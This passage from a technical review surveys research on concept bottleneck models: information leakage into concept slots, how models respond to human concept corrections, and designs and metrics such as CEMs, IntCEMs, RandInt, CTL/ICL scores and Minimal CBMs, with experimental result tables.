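A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. The scores always did better than the 0/1 values, but the 0/1 values also became quite informative. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that "hard" concepts, meaning 0/1 values, may leak too, but Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with hard concepts cannot leak, by definition. Much of this disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Information in a concept's true value does not count as leakage under the inequalities, even if the concept is meaningless. The experiment still shows that high label accuracy is poor evidence that a set of concepts is relevant to the task.

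How much information leaks also depends on the network's design. In an artificial task with two input features and three concepts, label accuracy was 74.5% with the true concepts and 95.9% with unbounded concept scores. Squashing the scores to between 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 89.5%, because it distorted the arrangement of the data and made the label harder to learn. The squashed bird model may therefore have been harder to train because the leaked information was harder to extract, in which case the two explanations of that model are the same.

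Leakage was most useful to the model when a concept was missing. In another experiment, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent yes/no concepts were true, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the joint model slots for only two of them. The true values of those two allow 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, because they agree half the time, which determines the label, and otherwise one has to guess. The model reached an AUC of 0.999. Each slot still predicted its own concept well, with an AUC of at least 0.97, but it also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

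One possible remedy is to add a spare slot with no assigned concept, where the model can encode the missing information. This design was later called a Hybrid CBM. Across repeated runs, however, the spare slot did not reliably represent the missing concept (AUC 0.4 ± 0.4), and the two original slots still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Joint training therefore did not keep the extra information out of the concept slots even when there was room for it elsewhere, which is a problem for any account in which simplicity alone determines where information is encoded.

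### Two causes and two remedies

Passing only 0/1 values to the label predictor prevents it from using small differences between scores but tends to lower accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attributed the drop in accuracy to two weaknesses that leakage had masked.

One is an incomplete concept set, and the other is an inflexible concept predictor, which predicts each concept separately. Suppose a beak is either hooked or straight and the encoder cannot determine which, so it gives both a probability of 0.5. A hard model draws 0/1 values from these probabilities, runs the label predictor on each draw and averages the answers. Because it draws the two concepts separately, a quarter of the draws have both kinds of beak and a quarter have neither. A label predictor that receives the two scores directly can learn that 0.5 and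 0.5 mean "one or the other".

To replace the inflexible predictor, Havasi and colleagues proposed an autoregressive one, which predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the values already drawn. Once a draw contains "hooked", the probability of "straight" can fall to almost zero. Unlike in an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting one concept can change the predictions for the others, including those earlier in the sequence, because the corrected value changes how much weight each draw receives.

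For an incomplete concept set, they added a side channel: 100 unnamed yes/no variables for the birds, or 20 for a second task with hospital records. The label predictor receives these along with the concepts, and they serve as the residual R. To measure how much the model needs them, the researchers defined a completeness score,

I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X),

which is the share of the available label information that the concepts contain. The unreliable messenger in the coin example would score 0.53, and a complete concept set scores 1.

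The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15 for patients at risk of deterioration, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both this task and CUB started with complete concept sets, so the first comparison tests only the autoregressive predictor. "Soft" models pass continuous scores to the label predictor. The concept columns give the share of cases in which every concept was predicted correctly.

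| Model | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: label right | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

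The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 identified 82.1% of the birds but almost never got all of a bird's concepts right. Requiring all 112 concepts to be right exaggerates the problem, since even Koh and colleagues' joint model, with an average error of 3.1%, gets three or four wrong per bird on average. Still, the two joint models have nearly the same species accuracy but very different concept accuracy, so the species prediction can't depend on accurate concepts.

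The autoregressive model had the best concept accuracy on both tasks and came within one point of the best label accuracy on the birds. Its two accuracies on the birds are almost equal, at 81.4% and 81.7%, as one would expect if the encoder mostly recognises the species and then reproduces its fixed concept profile. The gain on CUB may therefore be weak evidence that the model can identify a beak or a wing. The gain on the hospital task, from 38.7% to 41.0%, can't be explained this way, but it is much smaller.

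Havasi and colleagues then corrected concepts one group at a time. The independent and hard models improved, and the autoregressive one did best. The soft sequential and joint models got worse, and they still made mistakes after every concept was corrected. Koh and colleagues had seen their sequential bird model improve, so whether correction helps a sequential model seems to depend on details of the setup. The comparison on birds also doesn't isolate the effect of using soft or hard concepts, because the soft models had a linear label predictor and the hard ones had a two-layer network.

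To test the side channel, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concepts. The side channel raised the hard model's label accuracy to that of the soft joint model, and corrections still worked. On the hospital data, they were exactly as effective as in a model trained on all the concepts. On the bird data, they were less effective when only one or two concept groups were corrected, but soon caught up as more were corrected. This is an early case of a model that uses information beyond its concepts and still responds to corrections. However, each training pass on the hospital data took about 13 times as long as it did for a soft model. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also criticized the approach for struggling with interpretability and with separating the residual information from the concepts.

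### The case for removing leakage

Most researchers concluded from these experiments that they should remove leakage wherever possible. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this conclusion and groups the arguments for it into three kinds, which hold that leakage makes models less interpretable, less safe or harder to correct.

Mahinpei and colleagues illustrated the interpretability problem with a network whose concepts included "is a 1" and "is a 2", trained using a method that removes correlations between concept representations. The two concepts mattered equally for the label, but their final weights were 0.874 and 0.056, which would suggest that the first mattered far more. A separate network could also recover any of the task's three concepts from any part of the representation with over 95% accuracy, so the weights did not belong to single concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are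 Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds that leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly affect model performance. The safety argument concerns models that rely on misleading patterns and fail when conditions change. Researchers tested it mainly from 2025 onwards.

The strongest objection is that a correction may overwrite information the label predictor relied on. Havasi and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A joint model might score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, so the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores. When a user confirms that the animal has fur, the "fur" score becomes 1 and the comparison no longer works. This objection does not depend on how "interpretable" is defined. It predicts a measurable failure when users correct concepts, which is what concept bottlenecks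 are designed to let them do, and the falling curves of the soft models match that prediction.

The severity of the failure depends on whether the concept set is complete. If it is, the true concept values contain all the information in the image about the label. Overwriting a score then does harm only because the label predictor never learned to use true values, and independent training solves this by training the predictor on them. But fur and a tail are an incomplete set for cats and dogs, because they cannot separate the two animals. Once a correction has erased the difference between the scores, no label predictor can use those two concepts to tell a cat from a dog.

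Removing leakage from an incomplete model lowers its accuracy, as in the three-concept task, where the true values of two concepts allow only 75%. The overwriting argument does not require this loss, because it applies only to information in the concept slots, and information in a residual survives every correction. In 2020, however, Koh and colleagues worried that the label predictor might also infer the corrected concept from the residual, so that the correction would have little effect. They suggested restricting the residual during training so that it could not duplicate the concepts.

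## 2022 to 2024: models trained with simulated corrections

From 2022, several groups simulated corrections during training but left the residual free to duplicate the concepts. They replaced some of the predicted concepts with their true values before the label predictor f received them. They expected this to make f respond better to corrections when the model was in use.

The results depended on the model's design as well as its training, because a correction changes much more of f's input in some designs than in others.

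### What a correction overwrites

A Hybrid CBM has one number for each concept, plus extra activations (numbers that the network computes) with no assigned meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues had tried this design with one extra activation. The extra activations form the residual R, and a correction overwrites only the concept's own number. The Hybrid CBM that *Concept Embedding Models* tested on the CUB birds had 112 concept numbers and 1,680 extra activations, so correcting every concept left fifteen sixteenths of f's input unchanged.

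Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an existing network into a bottleneck model. One way to find a concept in such a network is to average its activations over images that have the concept, do the same for images that lack it, and take the difference as the concept's direction. An image's concept score then depends on how far its activations lie in that direction. A residual version of the model also gives f the original activations, a. In the form found in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the label probabilities are

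softmax([Ĉ | a]W + b),

where [Ĉ | a] is the list of concept scores followed by the activations, W holds the weights, b holds one constant per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each species' score is therefore the sum of a part from the concepts and a part from the activations, and a correction changes only the first part. In the sparrow example, correcting "striped breast" moved the sum from −0.5 to 0.3, which switched the answer to Le Conte's sparrow. If the activations contributed another −2, the total would move from −2.5 to −1.7, and the answer would still be "Savannah".

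A Concept Embedding Model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no separate block of free activations. It represents each concept i with two vectors, or lists of numbers: vᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present and vᵢ⁻ for when it is absent. The network computes both from the image. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is present, and f receives the mixture

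p̂ᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)vᵢ⁻.

Suppose p̂ᵢ is 0.1 and a birdwatcher confirms that the concept is present. The correction sets p̂ᵢ to 1, so the mixture of 0.1vᵢ⁺ and 0.9vᵢ⁻ becomes vᵢ⁺. The two vectors do not change, so they act as a residual. Two species with black wings can have different vectors for "black wings present", and this difference remains after the correction. In an ordinary bottleneck, where the scores were 0.9 and 0.7, the correction would erase the difference by setting both scores to 1.

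Probabilistic CBMs, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, represent each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. The spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the model is about the concept. A correction replaces the concept's representation with one of two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". These vectors are the same for every image, so the correction discards any other information the representation held.

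### What the CEM vectors contain

One of the artificial tasks in *Concept Embedding Models* makes the extra information easy to detect. The task has two yes/no concepts, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is true. Neither concept predicts the label on its own, and no weighted sum of the two gives the right answer. All the models had a linear f, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. A joint bottleneck model with scores between 0 and 1 reached 51% accuracy, and the CEM reached 99%. The CEM's f would have had the same limit if its vectors had been the same for every image, so the vectors must have varied with the image in a way that revealed the label, which is leakage by the earlier definition.

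Similarly, in the bird models, the images with the most similar vectors for "white wings" were mostly of birds of the same species. The researchers also trained a CEM and a Hybrid CBM on only 28 of the 112 concepts, then used a linear classifier to predict the other 84 from each model's representation. Accuracy was 94.3% for the CEM and 91.8% for the Hybrid CBM. The researchers took the CEM's higher accuracy as a sign of interpretability, but it also means that the CEM's vectors held a good deal of information about concepts for which it had no labels.

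The extra information improved accuracy before any corrections. On CUB, the CEM identified 77.1% of the birds, compared with 73.0% for the joint bottleneck and 70.7% for the Hybrid CBM. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, each label was a combination of eight yes/no attributes, giving 256 classes. The models received only six of these attributes as concepts, so the concept set was incomplete. The CEM reached 30.6% accuracy, the Hybrid CBM 30.2% and the joint bottleneck 25.1%.

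### RandInt

The CEM and the Hybrid CBM were almost equally accurate on CelebA, but they responded very differently to corrections. Part of the reason was RandInt, short for random intervention, which the researchers used when training the CEM. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the two vectors and the probability p̂ᵢ for every concept.
2. For each concept independently, a random draw replaces p̂ᵢ with the true value with probability p_int, which was 0.25 in the experiments.
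3. The label predictor receives the resulting mixtures and predicts the label.
4. The label loss and the concept loss update the network. If a replaced concept is truly present, vᵢ⁻ has a weight of zero in the mixture, so the label loss changes only vᵢ⁺. The concept loss still changes both vectors.

On CUB, this replaces 28 of the 112 concepts on average. The chance of replacing all 112 at once is about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁸, so f effectively never trains on an image with every concept corrected.

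CEMs trained with RandInt gained much more from corrections than CEMs trained without it. On CelebA, they also overtook the ordinary bottleneck models when most concepts had been corrected. Raising p_int lowered accuracy slightly on birds without corrections but made corrections more effective, though values above 0.25 brought little further gain.

Corrections barely changed the accuracy of the jointly trained Hybrid CBMs. These models were accurate before any corrections, but after several they were less accurate than even the ordinary bottlenecks. Using unbounded concept scores did not help. A Hybrid CBM's free activations can hold everything needed to predict the label, and ordinary joint training does not push f to use the concept values as well.

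When the researchers added RandInt to the other designs, the Hybrid CBM still performed far worse than the CEM. The ordinary bottleneck improved slightly on CUB and got worse on CelebA. Their explanation is that replacing a number in an ordinary bottleneck with a fixed 0 or 1 stops the label loss from updating the encoder through that number. If the concepts are incomplete, f may learn to rely less on each one. In a CEM, the label loss can still improve the vector that the correction selects.

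They also tested deliberately wrong corrections. These hardly affected the Hybrid CBM, because it made little use of its concepts. The CEM's accuracy fell only after a few wrong values, possibly because even the wrong vector carries some information about the label.

### Learning to receive help

RandInt picks the concepts to correct at random, and it gives a label error the same weight however many concepts have been corrected. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) introduced the intervention-aware Concept Embedding Model (IntCEM), which changed both. IntCEM has the same pairs of vectors as a CEM, plus a small network, called the policy, that chooses which concept to correct next.

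A training step begins by correcting each concept, or each group of mutually exclusive concepts, with probability 0.25. The policy then picks further concepts one at a time, using the current representation and the list of concepts already corrected. The number of further corrections, T, is random, with an upper limit that rises from two to six during training. The model predicts the label before and after these T corrections, and the total loss is

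L = λ_roll L_roll + L_pred + λ_concept L_concept.

L_concept is the usual concept loss. L_pred combines the label losses at the two points:

L_pred = (loss before + γᵀ × loss after) / (1 + γᵀ).

The main experiments use γ = 1.1, which gives the loss after one correction 52% of the weight. The loss after six corrections gets 64%, because 1.1⁶ is about 1.77. Training therefore penalizes a wrong answer more heavily after more corrections.

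At each step, the training program finds the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of the true label, and L_roll penalises the policy for choosing a different one. This search needs the true label, so it is possible only in training. The loss after the corrections also trains the policy directly.

The table shows average accuracy over five runs when the experimenters corrected concepts in random order. The reduced version of CUB has 22 concepts. "Joint CBM" means the version with scores between 0 and 1.

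| Task and share corrected | Independent CBM | Joint CBM | CEM | IntCEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, none | 60.3% | 75.0% | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| CUB, half | 92.2% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 96.1% |
| CUB, all | 99.0% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| Reduced CUB, none | 44.8% | 59.7% | 75.5% | 74.7% |
| Reduced CUB, half | 54.4% | 66.1% | 82.3% | 85.9% |
| Reduced CUB, all | 69.5% | 76.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| CelebA, none | 24.3% | 24.2% | 31.0% | 38.1% |
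| CelebA, half | 27.8% | 27.2% | 38.8% | 52.0% |
| CelebA, all | 29.4% | 29.4% | 48.1% | 70.0% |

The CelebA results are the most informative. After all six concepts are corrected, an ordinary bottleneck receives only their true values and must guess the other two attributes. Both ordinary models then reach about 29%. The IntCEM reaches 70%, so it must get most of the missing information from its vectors. It gains 32 points from the corrections, so it also uses the concepts. This combination of leaked information and corrected concepts is not what one would expect from the argument that all leakage should be removed.

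On the full CUB set, where the concepts determine the species, the CEM has no such advantage. The independent model overtakes it once half the concepts are correct, even though it identifies only 60% of the birds before corrections, compared with 76% for Koh and colleagues' independent model.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained an IntCEM with corrections chosen at random instead of by the policy. On the reduced CUB set, its accuracy after all corrections was 96.0%, almost the same as with the policy. On CelebA, accuracy dropped from 70.0% with the policy to 53.4% without it, which removed most of the gain over a CEM. The policy also helped at test time when only some concepts were corrected. On the full CUB set, accuracy after a quarter of the concepts were corrected was 94.1% if the policy chose them and 88.5% if they were chosen at random.

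The same training worked less well without the vectors. In ordinary bottlenecks with unbounded scores, it raised accuracy after many corrections, but the results varied widely between runs. With scores between 0 and 1, it did not help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Responding strongly to corrections also makes a model more vulnerable to wrong ones. An IntCEM's accuracy dropped sharply after a handful of wrong corrections, and dropped even faster when its own policy chose which concepts to correct. Training always supplies the true values, so the model isn't trained to discount wrong ones. A CEM, which responds less to corrections in general, loses less accuracy when they are wrong. In a hospital, where the person correcting the model may also be wrong, this difference could matter as much as the gains in the table.

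### Correcting a network that has no concept slots

All these models needed concept labels for their training images, but many existing networks were trained without them. Koh and colleagues had noted that a probe, a small model that predicts concepts from a network's activations, does not by itself allow corrections. Even if a combination of activations predicts "striped breast" well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only this concept changes.

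In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues proposed a way to do it. They need a finished network and a small set of images with concept labels. First they choose a layer, whose activations for an image they call z, and train a probe q to predict the concepts from z. When a person supplies concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′).

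The first term makes the probe's output match the person's values, and the second keeps z′ close to the original. A larger λ gives more weight to the person's values. The rest of the network then computes the label from z′.

With a linear probe, one concept and Euclidean distance, the best z′ differs from z only along the probe's direction. Any perpendicular movement would add distance without changing the probe's output, so the edit leaves the perpendicular components of z unchanged, including any label information they carry. Unlike in a Hybrid CBM, however, the correction changes activations that the network already uses to predict the label.

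Laguna and colleagues also turned intervenability into a formula. For a bottleneck model it is the average of

label loss before the correction − label loss after it,

taken over images and over a distribution π of possible corrections. For a network with a probe, the second loss is the one computed from z′. If corrections reduce the average loss from 1.2 to 0.4, intervenability is 0.8. A negative value means that corrections make predictions worse. The choice of π matters, because it determines which concepts a person corrects and how often. They also pointed out that a low value, like a flat intervention curve, is not always a fault.

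Because gradient descent can optimise this measure, they used it to fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further. The general loss is

(1 − β) × label loss before + β × label loss after,

but they set β to 1 in the experiments and trained only the layers after z. Those layers therefore trained entirely on edited activations, while the probe and the earlier layers stayed fixed.

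They compared the method with several alternatives on artificial data with 50,000 examples, 1,500 input values and 30 concepts. When the concepts determined the label, corrections helped the original network a little before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made them about as effective as in an ordinary bottleneck model. Corrections still helped when the labelled set was cut to 0.5% of its original size. When the concepts were incomplete, the original network was more accurate than the bottleneck model, and fine-tuning improved its response to corrections without losing that advantage. Corrections made the post-hoc bottleneck models worse in this setting, even with a residual added.

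The most realistic test used chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The label was whether the X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 attributes taken from radiologists' reports. Corrections did not help the original network. After fine-tuning, corrections helped, and the network outperformed the ordinary bottleneck model. Fine-tuning also slightly raised the network's AUC before any corrections, from 0.789 to 0.808, compared with 0.765 for the bottleneck model. For the post-hoc models, with or without a residual, corrections helped slightly, had no effect or made performance worse.

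One of the alternatives is almost a direct test of the Hybrid design with simulated corrections. The researchers appended the true concepts to the network's activations and retrained the final layers, hiding some concepts at random so the model could handle missing ones. On the incomplete artificial data, this model gained less from corrections than the network had before fine-tuning. The final layers received true concepts throughout retraining, but they also received the original activations unchanged.

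### One correction, several concepts

If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are grey, most of these models still give a grey tail the same probability as before. Havasi and colleagues' autoregressive predictor had avoided this but required considerable computation. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead used a multivariate normal distribution to capture the correlations between concepts, according to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

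In such a distribution, knowing one value changes the expected values of the others. Suppose the scores for "grey wings" and "grey tail" each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If a correction raises the wing score by 2, the expected tail score rises by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A single correction can therefore improve several predictions, but a wrong correction to the wing score can also make the tail prediction worse. This method addresses how a correction to one concept affects the predictions for others, but not whether f uses the concepts.

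### Leakage in the models that responded well

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured leakage, which is how much each concept's representation revealed about the other concepts beyond what the concepts themselves would predict. On CelebA, leakage was 30% for the joint bottleneck, 41% for the CEM and 51% for the IntCEM. Correcting all the concepts raised their accuracy by 5, 17 and 32 points respectively. The models with more leakage gained more, and the researchers suggested that leakage may be a "healthy byproduct" of richer concept representations.

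The bird results show a different order. On the reduced CUB set, the CEM had a leakage score of 42% and gained 16 points from corrections, while the IntCEM had a score of 39% and gained 22. The ordinary joint bottleneck had a score of 28% and gained 17. Leakage alone therefore doesn't predict how much a model gains from corrections.

Training on corrected concepts predicts how well a model responds to interventions better than room for leakage does. The CEM with RandInt responded better than the CEM without it, and the IntCEM responded better still. Laguna and colleagues' X-ray network began to respond only after fine-tuning on corrected activations. The jointly trained Hybrid CBMs hardly responded, although they had plenty of room for leakage, and they were trained without simulated corrections.

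There are exceptions in both directions. Some networks responded a little to corrections without having trained on them, such as Laguna and colleagues' original network on the artificial data. More importantly, RandInt did not fix the Hybrid CBM's poor response to corrections, and appending true concepts to a network's activations also worked poorly. In both cases, the concepts were a small addition to a large residual that could already predict the label. In CEMs and in networks with edited activations, a correction changes the vectors that carry the label information, so f's output is likely to change too.

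These experiments rarely varied the design and the training separately, so they can't establish how much each contributed. They also don't explain why f would use a corrected concept when the residual contains the same information. The loss for a corrected example is just as low if f gets the answer from the residual, so simulated corrections don't by themselves force f to use the concept.

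## 2025 to early 2026: measuring leakage, removing it, and testing it under distribution shift

The experiments with simulated corrections had produced models that leaked heavily and still improved when someone corrected them. Leakage might be harmful in itself, or only when the label predictor f uses it in a certain way. From 2025, researchers measured leakage precisely enough to compare it with intervention results, trained models to remove it, and corrected models on images unlike their training images.

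### Scoring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the two inequalities that define leakage into scores. The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of slot i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y)).

Dividing by the entropy of the label keeps the score between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because a slot that reveals less about the label than the true concept does has simply learned its concept badly. The interconcept leakage (ICL) of slots i and j is

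ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

This formula compares two slots, whereas the earlier inequality compared a slot with a true concept. A model's overall scores are averages over its slots and pairs of slots.

In the earlier toy task with two yes/no concepts, the slot with values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 has a CTL of (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. If the second slot contains exactly its true concept, the ICL is 0.5/√1.5, or about 0.41.

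Slots in trained networks take continuous values, so Parisini and colleagues estimated these quantities with a method based on the distance between each test example and its three nearest neighbours. Roughly, if examples with similar slot values also tend to have the same label, the slot and the label share information.

They then compared the scores with an intervention score, S_int, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts minus the model's accuracy after someone corrects every concept. An S_int of zero means the model uses the true concepts as well as its label predictor could.

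Two joint models trained on 3dshapes, a set of artificial images of coloured objects, show why ordinary accuracy is not enough to detect leakage. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. With λ = 0.1, S_int was zero. With λ = 0.01, it was 0.67, so intervening on concepts that were already on the right side of the cut-off reduced label accuracy from 100% to about 33%. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the second model.

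The main test used 60 or 70 joint models on each of six datasets, made from three artificial tasks in both a version with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related concepts. The table gives the correlation of each leakage score with S_int. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) is an older measure, computed by training small networks to predict the other concepts from each slot.

| Task | Relation between concepts | CTL | ICL | OIS |
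|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | weak | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | weak | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL did better than the older score on all six datasets, but ICL did better on only three. Parisini and colleagues describe all the CTL correlations as significant, although the one for TabularToy with strongly related concepts has a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 70% of the variation in S_int, and one of 0.54 for about 29%. Leakage scores therefore help predict how a bottleneck model will respond to full correction, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

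The correlations also can't separate how much the encoder leaks from how much f uses the leakage, because the two change together: when λ is low, the encoder leaks more and f learns from the leaky slots. S_int covers only the right end of the intervention curve, so it would miss the harm from partial corrections that Verghese and colleagues studied in October 2026.

A CEM can leak badly and still lose nothing when someone corrects all its concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that the CEM vectors clustered by label at every setting they tried. Stronger concept supervision removed leaked information from the concept probabilities, but the vectors then held more information about other concepts. S_int could still be zero because the "present" and "absent" vectors both carried label information, and f could use whichever one the correction selected. The researchers concluded that good intervention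 results do not make a CEM interpretable, which seems right if "interpretable" means that the prediction follows from the named concepts alone.

They also found that removing about a third of the concepts raised leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Using a linear f on a task that needed a nonlinear one raised it in seven of nine, because the encoder then has to do some of the computation that f can't and store the result in the slots. Koh and colleagues could not explain why their X-ray models responded less well to corrections with a linear f than with a three-layer one, and this leakage might be the reason. Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and very high values sometimes made it worse.

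They advise against using a concept-based model when the concept set is incomplete and nobody can label more concepts. This advice would have ruled out the incomplete CelebA task, where the IntCEM gained 32 points from corrections.

### Leakage beyond all the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, defined leakage as

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

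Leakage is the information about the label that the predicted concepts provide beyond what all the true concepts provide. One can estimate it by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and the other on the true and predicted concepts together. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses.

They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates fell as leakage decreased in nearly all settings, most consistently with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, so small values need caution.

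This measure can be zero even when CTL is positive. In the toy task, the two true concepts determine the label, so H(Y|C) and the leakage are both zero. But the first slot has a CTL of 0.62, and an f that uses its three levels gives the wrong answer after a correct intervention. On the majority-vote version of CUB, where the 112 concepts identify the species, the true value of the measure would be zero for every model, including those that get worse when their concepts are corrected.

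A score of zero here means only that the slots add nothing to the complete set of true concepts, so f may still use those concepts improperly, as it does in the toy task.

### Whether the encoder looks in the right place

Neither kind of score depends on which pixels the encoder uses. A concept predictor respects spatial locality if its prediction depends only on the relevant part of the input, such as the legs for "leg colour". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2023) tested this by changing parts of the input that should not matter to a concept. The predictions often changed, which agrees with Margeloiu and colleagues' earlier saliency maps for birds.

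Localisation inside the representation differs from spatial locality. It concerns which slot holds the label information that a concept provides, regardless of where in the image that information came from. An encoder that infers leg colour from the bird's head violates spatial locality, but its slot may still contain only the leg colour. An encoder that uses only the wing pixels would satisfy spatial locality, but it could give glossy black wings 0.9 and dull black wings 0.7, and its slot would then leak whatever the shade reveals about the species.

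Only localisation inside the representation directly affects whether f uses a corrected value. Spatial locality affects how much one can trust the uncorrected prediction, especially if the bird's head is hidden or the photograph comes from a different source.

### Removing leakage from the slots

The usual concept loss requires a slot to contain its concept, but does not require it to contain nothing else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, added that requirement. Their Minimal CBM (MCBM) minimises

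label loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σᵢ D_KL(p(zᵢ|x) ‖ q(zᵢ|Cᵢ)),

where zᵢ is the content of slot i. The encoder produces the distribution p from the image x, while q depends only on the true concept. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far p is from q and is zero when they are equal. If it is zero for every image, then I(Zᵢ;X|Cᵢ) = 0, so the slot contains nothing from the image beyond its concept. This is an application of the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only the information that a representation needs for its purpose.

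For a yes/no concept, q is centred at 3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. The encoder's distribution and q both have a standard deviation of 1, so the divergence between them is half the squared distance between their centres. Suppose the encoder centres "black wings" at 2.5 for one species and 3.5 for another. The divergence is then 0.125 for each photograph, and the encoder can reduce it to zero by using 3 for both species. The noise also makes it hard for f to use tiny differences, such as the one between 0.91 and 0.89 that an ordinary concept loss barely penalises. Corrections use q too, so f receives the kind of value it was trained on.

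To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some attributes from the concept set. They then measured how much of the remaining uncertainty about those attributes the slots removed once the concepts were known. AwA2 is a set of animal photographs, and Shapes3D is another name for 3dshapes.

| Dataset | Withheld information: CBM | MCBM, low γ | MCBM, high γ | Label accuracy: CBM | MCBM, low γ | MCBM, high γ |
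|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, a strong penalty removed the withheld information completely and label accuracy collapsed. The label was the object's shape, which the remaining concepts hardly predict. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect, since the model no longer relies on information outside its concepts, but a user who needs to know the shape would disagree.

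The penalty removed much less leakage on photographs. Even the strongest setting left 17.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.5% in the ordinary bottleneck, and lowered accuracy by about three points. The Shapes3D result with a low γ also shows a gap in the measure. The slots contained little about the withheld attributes, but the model still identified every shape, so the slots must have contained the shape itself, which the measure does not count.

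Correcting several concepts could increase the ordinary model's error on CIFAR-10 and CUB. The MCBMs with low and medium γ responded best, especially before all the concepts were correct. A higher γ helped mainly after many corrections. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, they responded almost identically.

The experiment does not establish whether removing leakage caused this improvement. The AwA2 result fits that explanation, but on CIFAR-10 the low-γ model had almost as much withheld information in its slots as the ordinary one. The loss also trained f on slot values centred on the same two points that a correction uses, which alone could make corrections less disruptive.

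Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, used a broader penalty. One version of their loss is

label loss + concept loss + β × I(X;Ĉ),

with β = 0.5 in the main experiments. The penalty applies to everything the slots reveal about the image, including the concepts themselves. A slot that correctly reports a concept present in half the images contains one bit about the image and pays for it, so the concept loss has to push in the other direction. Another version replaces I(X;Ĉ) with entropy terms and performed about as well.

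They added the penalty to several existing designs. On CUB, it raised the label accuracy of a joint model with scores between 0 and 1 from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and an IntCEM's from 75.9% to 77.3–77.8%. On aPY, another set of photographs with labelled attributes, it raised the joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and some models became slightly less accurate.

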